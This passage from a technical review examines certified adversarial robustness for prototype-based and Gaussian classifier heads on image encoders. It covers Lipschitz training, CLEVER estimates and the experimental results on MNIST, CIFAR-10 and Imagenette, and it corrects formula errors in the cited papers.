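Emmanouilidis and colleagues also adapt a more general result by Ambar Pal and colleagues, which guarantees that a robust classifier exists if each class lies almost entirely within a small region and few inputs from other classes come within 2ε of that region. For Gaussian classes, the natural regions are ellipsoids around the means. In two dimensions, again with D = 10 and ε = 1, circles of radius 4 leave out 0.034% of each class, and at most 0.003% of the other class comes within 2 units of a circle. The result therefore guarantees an error of at most 0.037%, which is more than ten times the true error of the nearest-centroid rule. In experiments on synthetic Gaussian data, Emmanouilidis and colleagues found that their direct certificate gave higher certified accuracies than the older method and came close to the accuracy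 under PGD.

They also state a theorem that the number of training examples needed to bring the fitted classifier's certified radius within a of the radius for the true Gaussians is proportional to (d/a)^(1/4), where d is the dimension. But their proof bounds the error by a multiple of (d/n)^(1/4) for n examples, which requires n to be proportional to d/a⁴. Ignoring constants, with d = 128 and a = 0.1, the stated formula gives about 6 examples per class and the corrected formula gives 1.28 million. The fitted classifier's certificate is valid in either case because it depends only on the boundaries that the classifier uses.

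*A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) describes a network whose prototypes, called components, have no fixed class and can contribute to several at once. As in the closely related radial basis function networks, the classifier uses the distance from the input to each component. A component can count as evidence for a class when it is close to the input or when it is far away, or it can have no influence. The bound (d₋ − d₊)/2 doesn't apply directly because no single distance decides the class, but the triangle inequality still limits how much each distance can change when the input is perturbed. If a component responds with exp(−distance²) and is 1 unit away, moving the input by up to 0.5 keeps the response between 0.11 and 0.78. Combining these ranges for all components certifies the prediction if the lowest possible score of the predicted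 class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

### Passing a certificate through an encoder

When the classifier uses an encoder's features, all these certificates cover changes in the features. They guarantee robustness to changes in the image only if there is a limit on how much the encoder can amplify a change in pixel values.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, state the condition that makes a certificate carry over. Suppose the head's prediction is constant within a distance ε of the features z(x), and the encoder satisfies

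‖z(x) − z(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Then the prediction for the image x is constant within a distance ε/L. To prove this, take any image x′ within ε/L of x. Its features lie within L · ε/L = ε of z(x), where the head still predicts the same class. With L = 5, the exact feature radius of 2 from the first example gives a certified image radius of 0.4, while the triangle bound of 1 gives only 0.2.

Khan and colleagues use the triangle bound and describe it as half the distance to the boundary. This is true in the example, but for features on the segment between two centroids, the bound equals the whole distance.

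Their definition requires the Lipschitz inequality to hold between x and every other image, but the proof needs it only between x and images within ε/L of x. A smaller L therefore certifies a larger radius but has to hold over a larger neighborhood. One can choose a radius ρ, prove that the inequality holds with some constant L between x and every image within ρ of x, and certify the smaller of ρ and ε/L. For example, if ε = 2 and L = 4 holds only up to a distance of 0.3, the certified radius is 0.3 rather than ε/L = 0.5.

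The difficult part is proving an upper bound on L that is small enough to be useful. Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. Some networks avoid the problem by using layers that cannot increase distances. One of these, built from orthogonal convolutions, had a certified accuracy of 61.0% at a radius of 1.58 in Voráček and Hein's MNIST comparison.

### Lipschitz training by sampling

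Khan and colleagues encourage a small L during training without proving one. For each training image x, they add Gaussian noise to produce a neighbor x′, and add this penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

max(0, ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² − L²‖x − x′‖²)

This needs one extra pass through the encoder, far less than adversarial training. They set L to 0.032 and the penalty weight to 10.

To separate the effects of the encoder and the head, they trained small convolutional encoders with and without the penalty, then froze them. They compared three heads on each encoder: the linear softmax head from training, a linear support vector machine (SVM), and generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ) with one prototype per class. Each GLVQ prototype is an image that the encoder maps into feature space. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 64×64-pixel version of Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognized ImageNet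 classes.

The penalty hardly changed clean accuracy on MNIST, but lowered it by 2 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8 to 10 points on Imagenette, where the constrained encoder also learned more slowly.

The clearest gains in robustness were on MNIST. Under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20, GLVQ with the Lipschitz-trained encoder kept 52.9% accuracy, while all three heads on the ordinary encoder fell to almost zero. The average ℓ2 changes found by the C&W attack show the contributions of both parts:

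| Encoder on MNIST | Linear | SVM | GLVQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Lipschitz-trained | 1.79 | 1.79 | 2.93 |

On MNIST, Lipschitz training of the encoder roughly doubled the perturbation needed to change the prediction with each head. Switching from a linear head to GLVQ had a slightly smaller effect, increasing the required perturbation by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 with either encoder.

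The encoder's effect mostly disappeared on the color images. On CIFAR-10, the average C&W change for GLVQ was 0.194 with either encoder. On Imagenette it rose from 0.387 to 0.414, but this was a smaller difference than the 0.08 to 0.10 by which the figures for the ordinary linear and SVM networks changed when the experiment was repeated. GLVQ still required larger changes than the other heads on both datasets, and Khan and colleagues conclude that the head matters most.

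The results under PGD were less consistent. Lipschitz-trained GLVQ was the most robust on CIFAR-10, but the SVM with the Lipschitz-trained encoder did better on Imagenette over most of the useful range of budgets. The paper also contradicts itself about the linear and SVM heads on CIFAR-10, where Lipschitz training clearly helped at small budgets according to the results section but brought no improvement according to the discussion.

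### The effect of the attack loss

The large effect of the head is surprising because GLVQ with one prototype per class has flat boundaries, like the other two heads. All three use identical features, so any real difference in robustness must come from where the boundaries lie.

Some of the difference may come from the attacks. Khan and colleagues attacked the linear and SVM heads using cross-entropy and GLVQ using its own loss, which in its standard form depends on

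(d₊ − d₋)/(d₊ + d₋)

This loss has the same weakness as the untargeted attack on MMC. In the first example, moving x from (0, 3) to (0, 10) raises the ratio from −0.25 to −0.04, although x stays 2 units from the boundary. It would be fairer to rewrite the GLVQ head as an equivalent linear head, as Khan and colleagues did for the SVM, and attack all three with the same margin loss.

They found a similar problem in their own preliminary tests. They had accidentally included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack maximized, which made the network look much more robust than it was. The final tests used FGSM, PGD with a single random start, and C&W. They left AutoAttack for future work.

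### Why the sampled constraint is not a certificate

At the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST still violated the constraint, as did 55% on Imagenette and 95% on CIFAR-10. The average stretch was 0.028 on MNIST, 0.041 on Imagenette and 0.081 on CIFAR-10, compared with the target of 0.032. Increasing the penalty weight from 10 to 100 reduced violations on Imagenette to 13%, but clean accuracy fell from 66% to 31%.

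The largest stretch must be well above these averages, because random noise rarely points in the most sensitive direction. The CIFAR-10 encoder turns 3,072 pixel values into 64 features. If it is roughly linear near an image, at most 64 independent directions in pixel space affect the features. The largest stretch is then at least √(3072/64), or 6.9, times the root-mean-square stretch under random noise, and up to 55 times if only one direction affects them.

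By this calculation, the largest stretch on CIFAR-10 is at least 0.56 for an average image, about 17 times the target. The same calculation for MNIST, with 784 pixel values and 16 features, gives at least 0.20, about six times the target. Using L = 0.032 in the formula ε/L would greatly overstate the safe radius. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their robustness results are empirical and do not claim certificates for the trained networks.

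### Estimated certificates for pretrained encoders

Emmanouilidis and colleagues report certified accuracies for a Gaussian head on a pretrained encoder, but these also depend on an estimate of L. They freeze FARE-4, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial images, and train a few extra layers to produce 128 features in which classes are well separated and each class has a similar spread in every direction. The Gaussian head uses the mean and covariance of each class.

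To estimate how much the encoder stretches changes near each image, they use CLEVER, a method based on extreme value theory. CLEVER estimates the largest slope from a sample and can miss a steeper direction. If it returns 2 when the true value is 4, the reported radius is twice what the theorem allows. Their CIFAR-10 results, in percent, are therefore estimates:

| Method | Clean images | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ2 budget 1 |
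|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian head, estimated | 90.1 | 84.5 | 78.2 | 40.5 |
| Randomized smoothing with adversarial training | 86.2 | 81.0 | 54.4 | 34.8 |
| Smoothed ensemble | 72.6 | 67.0 | 60.2 | 39.5 |

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Its guarantee holds with a chosen high probability, while the Gaussian head's robust accuracy is only an estimate, with no such guarantee. On ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 1, the Gaussian head had an estimated robust accuracy of 45.7%. The best smoothing method, which removes noise with a diffusion model, had a certified accuracy of 67.0%.

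The formula for the image radius also has an error. As printed, it multiplies only the square root in the denominator by L, but under the composition theorem the whole feature radius should be divided by L. With m = 16, c = 4, λ = 0 and L = 5, the printed formula gives 0.67 and the correct one gives 0.4. The proof uses a third formula, and the paper does not specify which version produced the results.

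Emmanouilidis and colleagues add a guarantee for features that are only approximately Gaussian. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real feature distribution to the fitted mixture is at most κ, certified accuracy is at most √(κ/2) lower under the real distribution than under the mixture. A divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 2 allows a loss of 100, which makes the bound useless. They report that every class passed a test of skewness and kurtosis, but this doesn't put an upper limit on the divergence. The proof also counts all inputs with stable predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct.

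None of these results shows how much the Gaussian head itself contributes. FARE-4 was already adversarially trained, and the experiments don't include a comparison with a linear head on the same features whose radius is calculated from the same estimates of L.
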